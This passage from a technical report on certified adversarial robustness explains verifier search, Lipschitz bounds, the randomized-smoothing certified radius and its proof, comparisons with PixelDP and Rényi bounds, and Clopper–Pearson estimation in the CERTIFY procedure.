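def size_from_check(check, high, steps):
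    low = 0.0                      # largest size proved so far
    for _ in range(steps):
        middle = (low + high) / 2
        if check(middle):
            low = middle
        else:
            high = middle
    return low
```

For the input with scores of 0.8 and 0.1, `check` tests L against all the allowed pairs of ε and δ, and `high` starts at 0.16. The check passes at 0.08, fails at 0.12 and 0.10, passes at 0.09, fails at 0.095 and 0.0925, and passes at 0.09125. These seven checks narrow the interval to 0.00125, and the program reports 0.09125, just below the exact 0.0917. It must return `low` rather than the last midpoint, because only `low` is always a certified size.

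*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes a search that doesn't require knowing a failing size in advance. It starts with a small perturbation, such as 1/255 in the ∞-norm, doubles it until the proof fails, and then halves the remaining gap.

As the attack size grows, the true answer to whether a prediction is robust can change from yes to no but never back, because the set of attacks up to size 0.5 includes all attacks up to size 0.4. A program's answers may not follow this pattern. For example, it may run out of time at 0.4 but prove robustness at 0.5. Binary search still returns a valid size in that case, since every yes is a proof, but it may miss a larger one.

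Cohen and colleagues used binary search to compare smoothing with a method by Wong and colleagues, whose published code accepted a radius and returned TRUE or FALSE. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Cohen and colleagues searched for the largest radius that returned TRUE and compared it with their own certified size. They did this for three networks that Wong and colleagues had trained for attack sizes of 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51. Those sizes are measured on rescaled pixels, not on the 0–1 scale used elsewhere in this report.

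### Sizes from a Lipschitz constant

Some methods without noise give a size directly, by dividing a margin by a slope as for the linear classifier. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, bound a network's steepest slope anywhere, called its Lipschitz constant, and certify every Euclidean perturbation smaller than

M / (√2 · K),

where K is the bound and M is the gap between the network's two highest outputs, measured before the final step that turns outputs into scores between 0 and 1. The factor √2 allows for the worst direction of change. If the list of outputs moves by a distance d, the top output can fall by d/√2 while the runner-up rises by d/√2, which closes a gap of √2 · d. With M = 6 and K = 20, the certified size is 6/28.3, or 0.21.

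Tsuzuku and colleagues get K by combining bounds for the separate layers. They multiply the bounds for layers in sequence, as with PixelDP's sensitivities, and add them where a network adds the outputs of two branches. They do this once per network, and certifying an input then takes one ordinary run, with no sampling and so no sampling error.

The bound K on the network's slope is loose because it is computed by combining the layers. For a network with ordinary training, K was an estimated 40 times the actual steepest slope. Using the steepest slope over all inputs instead of the slope near each image added a factor of only 1.13, and the gap between the local slope and the smallest attack found added a factor of 1.82. Together these make the certified size about 80 times smaller than that attack. Most of the looseness comes from combining the layers, so computing the slope near each input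 would help mainly by avoiding that step.

They reduce the loss by training the network for the certificate. During training, they add √2 · c · K to the output of every wrong label, where c is the size they want to certify. The correct label must win by a margin large enough for that size, so the network learns a smaller K or a larger M. Cohen and colleagues later compared one of these networks with a smoothed classifier on photographs of house numbers. Smoothing certified more correct predictions, although its base network was also larger.

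### Exact and bound-propagation verifiers

Most other deterministic methods check robustness at a fixed attack size. They analyse the bare network and are either exact or conservative. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that no attack of that size works or finds one that does. A conservative verifier either finds a proof or gives up, so a prediction that it fails to certify may still be robust. PixelDP's check is also conservative.

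Many conservative verifiers work by bound propagation. They start with the range that each input entry can take under attack and calculate, layer by layer, the range that each unit of the network can take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, whose output is

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The classifier returns one label if its output is positive and the other if it isn't. Here the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An ∞-norm attack of size L can change both inputs by up to L, so the first term is at least 0.8 − 2L and the second is at most 0.2 + 2L. The output is therefore at least 0.6 − 4L, which is positive for L below 0.15.

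The true robust distance is twice as large. The bound assumes that x₂ takes its lowest value in both terms, which can happen, but it also assumes that x₁ is low in the first term and high in the second, although x₁ must have the same value in both. At L = 0.2, this verifier therefore fails to certify a prediction that no attack of that size can change.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers the loss. If x₁ is at least x₂, and their sum is positive, the output simplifies to 2x₂, which stays positive until L reaches 0.3. If x₁ is less than x₂, the second term is zero and the output stays positive until L reaches at least 0.4. The output is therefore positive in both cases for every L below 0.3, and at 0.3 the attacker can lower x₂ to zero and change the label. Verifiers that use this approach, called branch and bound, keep splitting on individual units until the bounds settle every case.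 This is difficult for a network with thousands of units, which can have an enormous number of cases.

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares these verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams with thirteen tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For robustness problems, the property includes a fixed attack size. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

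α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition by combining bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. In the main track, it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The test problems now include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the problems for that classifier let the attacker change only one pixel. Transformers, the architecture behind most current large models, remain hard to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

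Even a yes-or-no check at one fixed size doesn't always give an answer. One of the organisers trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. For the worst of the six classifiers, the verifier proved that the prediction was both correct and robust to ∞-norm attacks of size 2/255 on 60.3% of the images, but it ran out of time on another 14.3%. The true share of correct and robust predictions could therefore be from 60.3% to 74.6%.

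Deterministic proofs have no failure probability from sampling, but they depend on correct software. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Near the decision boundary, tiny rounding differences between two programs that run the same network can make a counterexample valid in one and invalid in the other. Ladner and colleagues had to introduce a separate category for such cases. They are common in binary search because it keeps moving towards the size at which the label changes.

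### The cost of searching with a verifier

A verifier has to start a new proof for each attack size, whereas PixelDP can reuse its scores. Bosman and colleagues searched over 200 attack sizes between 0.001 and 0.399, using a verifier with a limit of one hour per check. Eight checks should be enough for 200 sizes if every check returns an answer. Time-outs and memory failures raised the average to 12.7 checks, and finding the size for one small digit image took an average of 2.8 hours of processor time.

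Testing two sizes at once reduced the average wait from 2.7 hours to 1.9, but used more processor time in total. If the verifier proves that no attack works at the larger size, the search can cancel the check at the smaller one, and if it finds an attack at the smaller size, it can cancel the check at the larger. For the more complex networks for small photographs and traffic signs, the searches left gaps too wide to give dependable sizes.

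The verifier's time limit can therefore determine the size a search reports. *FocusBranch* (2026) introduces a verifier for attacks that change a few pixels, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per check. It verified 99.8% of the candidate cases for three pixels and 98.8% for four, but 86.6% for five. When a check at five pixels runs out of time, the search reports four, even if the prediction would survive changes to five or more.

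Some tools include the search, and others don't need it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes FastLin, a conservative verifier whose main loop is a binary search for the largest allowable perturbation. MarabouOpt, which Bosman and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their search, solves directly for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

### When a yes or no is enough

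If a specification already fixes the attack size, a certified size adds little to the decision. Suppose a sensor's documented error is at most 0.05, and any prediction that isn't robust at 0.05 is sent to a person. Predictions with certified sizes of 0.06 and 0.12 are treated the same, since neither is sent. The sizes become useful if the operator switches to a less accurate sensor, because the operator can compare the stored sizes with the new limit without certifying the inputs again.

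Some properties have no attack size to maximise. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its properties restrict the networks' output for given ranges of the aircraft's state, and a safety engineer needs to know whether each one holds. A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins contains both kinds of question. Its networks predict how much longer a mechanical component will last. Some of its properties require the prediction to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges, which is a yes-or-no question. Others require the prediction to stay stable when the readings change by between 5% and 40%. For a given set of readings, the largest tolerable change would answer all of these variants.

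## What is the largest size that the noise and the scores can justify?

For Gaussian noise and Euclidean attacks, the exact formula of Cohen and colleagues gives the largest size:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.8 and 0.1, R is 0.53, about three times the 0.18 that PixelDP certifies from the same noise and scores.

### The normal distribution function and its inverse

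Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the point below which that share of draws falls.

| p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ⁻¹(p) | −1.28 | −0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

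The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). For the running example, R = 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.282) = 0.531. Python's standard library includes the inverse:

```python
from statistics import NormalDist

def exact_size(p_a, p_b, sigma):
    inverse = NormalDist().inv_cdf
    return sigma / 2 * (inverse(p_a) - inverse(p_b))
```

`exact_size(0.8, 0.1, 0.5)` returns 0.5308. The function raises an error if a score is exactly 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite there. An infinite size makes sense in that case because Gaussian noise can reach any part of the input space, so a label can get every vote only if the base classifier returns it practically everywhere. But R grows slowly as the top score approaches 1. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, top scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give sizes of 1.28σ, 2.33σ and 3.09σ.

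### The worst possible base classifier

The proof starts by fixing one attack, a perturbation v of length L. (The papers call this perturbation δ, but this report uses δ for the privacy parameter.) The attack shifts the center of the noisy copies from x to x + v. Suppose the base classifier returns label A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The proof uses only this fact about the classifier to calculate how small A's share of the noisy copies of x + v could be.

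Take any point z, and let t be its distance from x measured along the direction of the attack, with negative values for points behind x. Then

density of the attacked cloud at z / density of the original cloud at z = exp((Lt − L²/2)/σ²).

The ratio depends only on t because the terms for all other directions cancel out, so the number of pixels doesn't appear in R. The next table divides the space into strips along the attack direction, for an attack of size L = σ.

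| Position t | Share of original cloud | Share of attacked cloud | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −σ | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| −σ to 0 | 34.1% | 13.6% | 0.40 |
| 0 to σ | 34.1% | 34.1% | 1.0 |
| σ to 2σ | 13.6% | 34.1% | 2.5 |
| above 2σ | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 |

Suppose label A has 84.1% of the original cloud. If A has the first three strips, the attack reduces its share to 50.0%. If A has every strip except the first, which is also 84.1%, the attack increases its share to 97.7%. The attack reduces A's share the most when A's region consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and here the boundary is at right angles to the attack.

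The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other region gives the label a smaller share under attack. Let S be the half-space that contains exactly p_A of the original cloud, and let k be the density ratio at its boundary. Any other region with at least the same share must leave out part of S and make up for it with points outside S. If the omitted part holds a share m of the original cloud, it holds at most k·m of the attacked cloud, because the ratio inside S is at most k. The added part holds at least m of the original cloud, and its ratio is above k, so it holds at least k·m of the attacked cloud. The swap therefore can't reduce the label's share.

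By the same argument in reverse, the runner-up's share grows the most if its region is a half-space on the far side, in the direction of the attack.

### Solving for the attack size

Along the attack direction, the original cloud is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the top label's half-space ends at t = c, its share of that cloud is Φ(c/σ). Setting this equal to p_A gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The attacked cloud has mean L, so its share in the same half-space is Φ((c − L)/σ). Under an attack of size L,

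- the top label's score is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ), and
- any other label's score is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + L/σ).

Φ is an increasing function, so the top label stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + L/σ,

which rearranges to L < R.

In the running example, an attack of size 0.5 leaves the top label with a score of at least 0.437 and the runner-up with at most 0.389. At size 0.55, these limits are 0.398 and 0.428, so the proof fails. The two limits meet at 0.413, at size 0.531. At PixelDP's certified size of 0.181, its inequalities allow both scores to reach 0.302. The exact limits at that size are still far apart, at 0.684 and 0.179.

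The theorem also holds when p_A is a lower bound on the top label's score and p_B is an upper bound on every other label's score. If the network adds noise after a first layer with sensitivity Δ, the certified size is R/Δ.

### Why no larger size follows

Cohen and colleagues show that R is the best possible by constructing a base classifier that has the given scores at x and fails just beyond R. It returns A wherever t is at most σΦ⁻¹(p_A), B wherever t is at least −σΦ⁻¹(p_B), and other labels in the strip between. In the running example, A's region ends at t = 0.421 and B's begins at t = 0.641. With the cloud centred on x, A gets 80% of the votes, B gets 10%, and the strip gets the rest.

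The midpoint between the two boundaries is at 0.531, which is R. An attack of that size centres the cloud on the midpoint, where A and B get equal shares. A larger attack moves the centre closer to B's region, so B gets the larger share. Anyone who knows only the noise scale and the two scores can't rule out this classifier, and so can't certify more than 0.531.

The construction works in every direction, so the perturbations that can be certified from these three numbers form exactly a ball of radius R. But each direction has a different worst classifier, and a real network may resemble none of them. The network's true robust distance can then be much larger than R, and extra information about the network can sometimes justify a larger certified size.

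The two regions must not overlap, which requires p_A + p_B to be at most 1. If an upper bound for p_B is so loose that the sum exceeds 1, replacing it with 1 − p_A gives a larger size. The construction also needs enough other labels to fill the strip without any scoring above p_B. True scores always meet this requirement, but bounds may not. For example, in a classifier with three labels, if neither losing label can score above 0.1, the top label must score at least 0.8, so a program that has only established a lower bound of 0.6 can use 0.8 instead.

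### A limit on the slope of averaged scores

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the two limits above shows that an attack of size L changes Φ⁻¹ of any label's smoothed score by at most L/σ, which is equivalent to the theorem. The transformed scores therefore have a slope of at most 1/σ, however abruptly the base classifier's output changes. The margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of attack size. R is the margin divided by this maximum slope, as for the linear classifier.

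The original theorem covers vote shares, and two papers independently showed that the same limit holds for averaged scores. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, needed this result to certify saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. They turn each score into a random vote. If a label scores 0.6 on a noisy copy, it wins that copy's vote with probability 0.6. The label's overall probability of winning a vote then equals its average score, and because the Neyman–Pearson lemma allows random classifiers, the theorem for vote shares also applies to averaged scores.

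Salman and colleagues (2019) calculate the slope directly in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Among all base classifiers that give a label an average score of p, they find the one whose average rises fastest as the input moves in a given direction. Another swapping argument shows that it is again a half-space, with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Its smoothed score has slope φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve. This slope is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.28/σ at p = 0.8, and only 0.027/σ at p = 0.99, so a score near 0 or 1 can change only slowly. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the score stretches the ends of the scale just enough to make the maximum slope 1/σ at every p.

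Using the same slope limit for all raw scores loses this advantage. Salman and colleagues also prove a limit of √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, on the slope of the raw score. This limit certifies a size of 0.22 in the running example, and never more than 0.63σ. They write that it gives the same guarantee as the Φ⁻¹ version when the scores are close together, but that would require a constant half as large. Their proof allows scores from −1 to 1, while the actual range is 0 to 1. With the actual range, the steepest possible slope is 0.40/σ, which doubles the certified size to 0.44, still less than the exact formula gives, and raises the ceiling to 1.25σ.

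No formula that uses only the average scores can certify a larger attack size, because the worst-case classifiers give every noisy copy a score of 0 or 1, and these are also valid scores to average.

### One score or two

Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, putting 1 − p_A in its place gives a simpler formula that is also valid:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is exact for a classifier with two labels. With more labels, it assumes that the runner-up gets every vote that the top label doesn't, so it may certify a smaller attack size than the two-score formula. The table uses σ = 0.5.

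| p_A | p_B | One-score size | Two-score size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.421 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.421 | 0.792 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.127 | 0.194 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | none | 0.179 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | none | 0.068 |

The one-score formula certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less, because a single rival could then have at least as many votes. In the fifth row, the top label has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, so the one-score formula certifies nothing, but the two-score formula certifies almost as much as it does for scores of 0.6 and 0.3.

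Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the second score helps most when the noise is strong, because strong noise spreads the votes over more labels. The certification program of Cohen and colleagues still uses the one-score formula, which requires a confidence bound for only one label.

### The bound from Rényi divergence

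The Rényi divergence behind the earlier bound of Li and colleagues depends on a parameter called the order, which is λ here and α in their paper. If P gives the labels probabilities p₁, p₂, … and Q gives them q₁, q₂, …, the divergence of order λ > 1 is

D(Q‖P) = (1/(λ − 1)) · log Σ qᵢ^λ / pᵢ^(λ−1).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are a distance L apart, the sum becomes an integral and the divergence is λL²/(2σ²). Running the base classifier on every noisy copy and keeping only the labels can't increase the divergence. The divergence between the vote shares with and without an attack of size L is therefore at most λL²/(2σ²).

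The remaining step is to find how large a divergence is needed to change the winner. Li and colleagues prove that it must be at least

−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ)))^(1/(1−λ)).

The smallest change in the scores that removes the top label from first place brings it level with the runner-up. M is a type of mean of their two scores, equal to the harmonic mean when λ = 2 and approaching the geometric mean as λ approaches 1. When the scores differ, M is below their ordinary average, so the expression inside the logarithm is below 1 and the required divergence is positive. The required divergence grows as the scores get further apart.

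If the divergence that an attack can cause is smaller than the divergence needed to change the winner, the label is safe. Solving for L gives a certified size of

σ · √(−(2/λ) · log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)),

and a program searches for the λ that makes it largest. In the running example, λ = 2 gives M = 0.178 and a size of 0.443. The best order is about 1.36, where the size is 0.456.

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues restate this bound with an outer exponent of 1 − λ instead of 1/(1 − λ), which appears to be a misprint. A program that followed the printed formula would report about 0.68 for the running example. The largest size these scores can justify is 0.531, so the certificate would be false. The error probably affects only the text, because their plots correctly show the Rényi bound below their own.

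The Rényi bound is smaller than R because it does not account for the divergence lost when the base classifier turns noisy copies into labels. None would be lost only if the density ratio were constant within each label's region. For Gaussian noise, the ratio changes continuously along the attack direction, so a finite number of labels always loses some divergence.

The three formulas compare as follows at σ = 0.5:

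| p_A | p_B | PixelDP | Rényi | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.163 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.337 | 0.421 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.456 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.625 | 0.732 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.277 | 0.954 | 1.163 |

In these rows, the Rényi bound certifies between 80% and 86% of the exact size. PixelDP certifies between 24% and 34%.

### Where PixelDP loses

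Most of the gap between PixelDP's certified size and the exact formula's comes from the classical noise calibration. Keeping the robustness condition but calculating δ from Balle and Wang's exact condition raises the certified size in the running example from 0.18 to 0.46, which closes about 80% of the gap. The search over ε then selects ε near 0.25 and δ near 0.28, instead of 0.9 and 0.056.

The rest of the loss comes from describing the noise with a single pair of ε and δ. Such a pair limits how far an attack can raise a share of p to e^ε · p + δ, which is a straight line in p. The true limit for Gaussian noise is the curve Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + L/σ). Each exact pair gives a line that touches this curve at one value of p and lies above it everywhere else.

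The top label and the runner-up need different lines. In the running example, with an attack of size 0.531, the line that touches the curve at the runner-up's score of 0.1 has ε = 0.80. The tightest limit for the top label comes from the votes against it, which start at 0.2, and the line that touches the curve there has ε = 0.33. Under this limit, the votes against the top label can rise to at most 0.587, so the top label keeps at least 0.413. PixelDP uses the same (ε, δ) pair for both labels and never applies the inequality to the votes against the top label. With the best line for each label, the privacy inequality gives the exact size of 0.531.

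### Gaussian differential privacy

Gaussian differential privacy, which Dong, Roth and Su introduced in 2019, replaces the single pair with the whole curve. It describes privacy as a guessing game. Someone sees the output of one noisy run and has to guess whether the input was x or the attacked input x′. A false alarm is a guess of x′ when the input was x, and a miss is a guess of x when the input was x′. For Gaussian noise and an attack of size L, a guesser whose false-alarm rate is a must have a miss rate of at least

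G(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − L/σ).

Lyu and colleagues derive the certified size from two such guessers. One guesses x′ whenever the base classifier returns the runner-up. With σ = 0.5, L = 0.5 and a runner-up score of 0.1, this guesser has a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so its miss rate is at least G(0.1) = 0.611. It misses whenever the base classifier returns any other label on the attacked input, so the runner-up's score there is at most 1 − 0.611 = 0.389.

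The other guesser picks x′ whenever the label is not the top one. Its false-alarm rate is 0.2, so its miss rate is at least G(0.2) = 0.437. It misses exactly when the base classifier returns the top label on the attacked input, so the top label's score there is at least 0.437. Both limits match those from the Neyman–Pearson argument, and solving for the attack size at which they are equal gives R again.

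Differential privacy also has rules for combining several noisy computations. Lyu and colleagues use these rules to certify defences that process an input in more than one noisy step.

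## How is the size estimated from a limited number of noisy runs?

The formulas for the certified size need each label's smoothed score, which is the probability that the base classifier returns that label when noise is added to the input. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural network, because for a large image the regions where the classifier returns each label are too complicated to measure. A program can only estimate it by running the base classifier on randomly drawn noisy copies of the input and counting how often it returns each label.

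The score estimated from the vote count can be too high or too low. If a label's true score is 0.8, 1,000 runs might give it 820 votes, for an estimate of 0.82. With σ = 0.5, the one-score formula then gives a size of 0.458, but the true score justifies only 0.421. Sizes calculated this way would be too large about half the time.

A certification program therefore replaces p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound, chosen so that both hold with high probability. When both hold, the certified size is no larger than the size computed from the true scores.

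### Hoeffding's inequality

PixelDP averages scores between 0 and 1, and Lecuyer and colleagues bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value. With n runs and K labels, every true smoothed score lies within

√(ln(2K/α) / (2n))

of its measured average, with probability at least 1 − α. Here α is the failure probability, not the perturbation α of the norm formula. The 2K appears because each label has an upper and a lower bound, and each of these 2K bounds gets an equal part of α. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most α, even if the failures are related.

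With 300 runs, ten labels and 95% confidence, α is 0.05, the logarithm is ln 400 = 5.99, and the half-width is √(5.99/600), or about 0.10. Measured scores of 0.8 and 0.1 therefore give a lower bound of 0.7 and an upper bound of 0.2. At σ = 0.5, using these bounds instead of the measured scores reduces the attack size that PixelDP certifies with Gaussian noise from 0.181 to 0.103.

The half-width grows slowly with the number of labels, and 1,000 labels would raise it only to 0.13. Halving it takes four times as many runs. The half-width is the same for a measured score of 0.5 as for one of 1, although scores that average near 1 can vary much less between runs. Lecuyer and colleagues offer empirical Bernstein bounds as an alternative, which are tighter when the scores vary little from run to run.

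### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Votes allow a sharper bound because each run either returns a given label or doesn't. The label's count therefore follows a binomial distribution, whose probabilities can be calculated directly. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound, published in 1934, is the score at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. At any lower score, that probability would be below α.

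*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with two runs and α = 0.05. A label with score p wins both votes with probability p², which equals 0.05 when p is 0.224, so two votes give a lower bound on p of 0.224. The label wins at least one vote with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.025, so one vote gives a bound of 0.025, and no votes give a bound of 0.

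The Clopper–Pearson bound improves most on Hoeffding's when nearly all runs return the same label. If all 300 runs in the PixelDP example returned the same label, Hoeffding's lower bound on that label's probability would be 0.90 and the Clopper–Pearson bound would be 0.98, at the same failure probability. In the one-score formula, these bounds give certified sizes of 1.28σ and 2.06σ.

### The CERTIFY procedure

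Cohen and colleagues combine the Clopper–Pearson bound with the one-score formula in a procedure called CERTIFY. By default, it uses 100 runs to pick the label, 100,000 to bound its score, and α = 0.001. In Python:

```python
from statistics import NormalDist
from scipy.stats import beta

def certify(count_votes, sigma, n0=100, n=100_000, alpha=0.001):
    first = count_votes(n0)                # votes for each label
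    label = max(first, key=first.get)
    k = count_votes(n).get(label, 0)       # fresh votes for that label
    p_a = beta.ppf(alpha, k, n - k + 1) if k > 0 else 0.0
    if p_a <= 0.5:
        return None                        # abstain
    return label, sigma * NormalDist().inv_cdf(p_a)
```

The function `count_votes(m)` runs the base classifier on m new noisy copies of the input and returns the number of votes for each label.

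The first two lines pick the label with the most votes. A small number of runs is usually enough, because the top label tends to win by a wide margin. If two labels have true scores of 0.52 and 0.48, the vote over 100 runs is wrong about a third of the time. The guarantee still holds when the wrong label is picked, because that label's true score is at most one half, and its lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. CERTIFY then almost always abstains. In this example, abstaining loses a certified size of only 0.04σ.

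The third line counts new votes instead of reusing the first batch, because a label that wins a batch probably won partly by chance, which biases its count there upwards. If two labels were equally likely, a program that used a single batch for both steps could fail at twice the allowed rate α, because either label could get a high count by chance.

The fourth line calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is a quantile of the beta distribution. The published code passes `2*alpha` to a library function for two-sided intervals, because that function splits the allowed error probability equally between the two ends and CERTIFY needs only the lower one. Passing `alpha` would give a valid but slightly smaller size.

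CERTIFY abstains if the bound is one half or less. Otherwise, its last line returns the label and its one-score size. To avoid abstention, a label needs at least 66 votes out of 100, or about 50,490 out of 100,000.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the chosen label gets 80,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on its score is 0.7961, Φ⁻¹(0.7961) is 0.828, and the certified size is 0.414. A known score of exactly 0.8 would give 0.421, so the sampling error costs less than 2%. With fewer runs and the same share of the votes, it costs more:

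| Runs (n) | Votes for the label | Lower bound on p_A | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.654 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.758 | 0.351 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.787 | 0.399 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.796 | 0.414 |

The routine has hardly changed since 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) says the typical implementation uses a small first batch of noisy runs, a much larger second batch and a Clopper–Pearson bound. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same steps to certify perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints for recognising altered copies of an image.

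### What the failure probability covers

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label and a size R for which the smoothed classifier gives that label at every input closer than R. With α = 0.001, the chance of a false certificate on any one input is at most 0.1%. It is often lower, because R can be smaller than the true robust distance even when the bound used to compute it is too high.

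The 0.1% applies to each use of the procedure, not to each size it returns. If two labels are exactly tied on each of 10,000 inputs, CERTIFY abstains on about 9,990 of them, and the ten or so sizes it returns are all based on a false bound.

Repeating the procedure also weakens the guarantee. A program that runs CERTIFY ten times on one input and keeps the largest size has a failure probability of up to 1%. The same problem arises if the program adds more noisy runs because the first count gave a small size. Deciding whether to continue based on the votes so far requires a different kind of bound.

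The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier with its exact scores, but a deployed system must also estimate its predictions. Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure, PREDICT, which compares the votes for the top two labels and abstains if the lead could be due to chance. It returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 runs were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong, and accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% between 100 and 10,000 runs.

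An attacker can exploit these abstentions with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified size. It can't change the smoothed classifier's label, but it may bring the top two scores so close that PREDICT usually abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller size, within which the top label's score stays ahead by a chosen margin.

### The sampling ceiling

Even if every run votes for the same label, the certified size is limited. A label with score p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so the largest size that CERTIFY can return is

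σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 1.5σ for 100 runs, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. This limit exists because a label with a true score of 0.99993 would win all 100,000 votes about once in a thousand attempts, so a unanimous vote can't rule that score out.

Raising the ceiling takes a rapidly growing number of runs. Cohen and colleagues say that reaching 4σ takes roughly 100,000 runs, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 5σ would need 24 million. Reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the ceiling at 100,000 runs only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

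Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified size of at least T. As T increases, this share falls gradually, then drops to zero once T passes the ceiling. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images correctly at size 1.5 and none at 2.0, which is above the ceiling of 1.91. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, where the ceiling is 0.95, the share was 25% at 0.75 and zero at 1.0. The sudden drop comes from the limited number of runs, not from sudden fragility in the smoothed classifier, and would occur at a larger T with more runs.

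The paper's summary of its ImageNet results gives a certified accuracy of 19% at size 2.0 for the classifier with σ = 0.5. This is a mistake, because the ceiling for that classifier is below 2.0. The detailed results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.

### Computing costs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which takes about 42 hours at that speed, but only 500 ImageNet images. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict certified sizes, estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by the standard method takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

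Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 runs were typically enough to certify a prediction with PixelDP. Those runs took 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single run. For a prediction without a certificate, 25 runs were enough.

PixelDP was faster only because it used far fewer runs. Its runs took about 1.4 milliseconds each, while those of Cohen and colleagues took about 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet. Precise scores also helped PixelDP less, because the sizes it certifies with Gaussian noise level off as predictions become confident. The exact formula's sizes keep growing, but only if there are enough runs to show that a score is very close to 1.

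Many experiments now use fewer runs. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports a test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that used 100 runs per image to pick the label and 10,000 to bound its score. The test took 7,562 seconds, or about 0.76 seconds per image.

### Randomised Clopper–Pearson bounds

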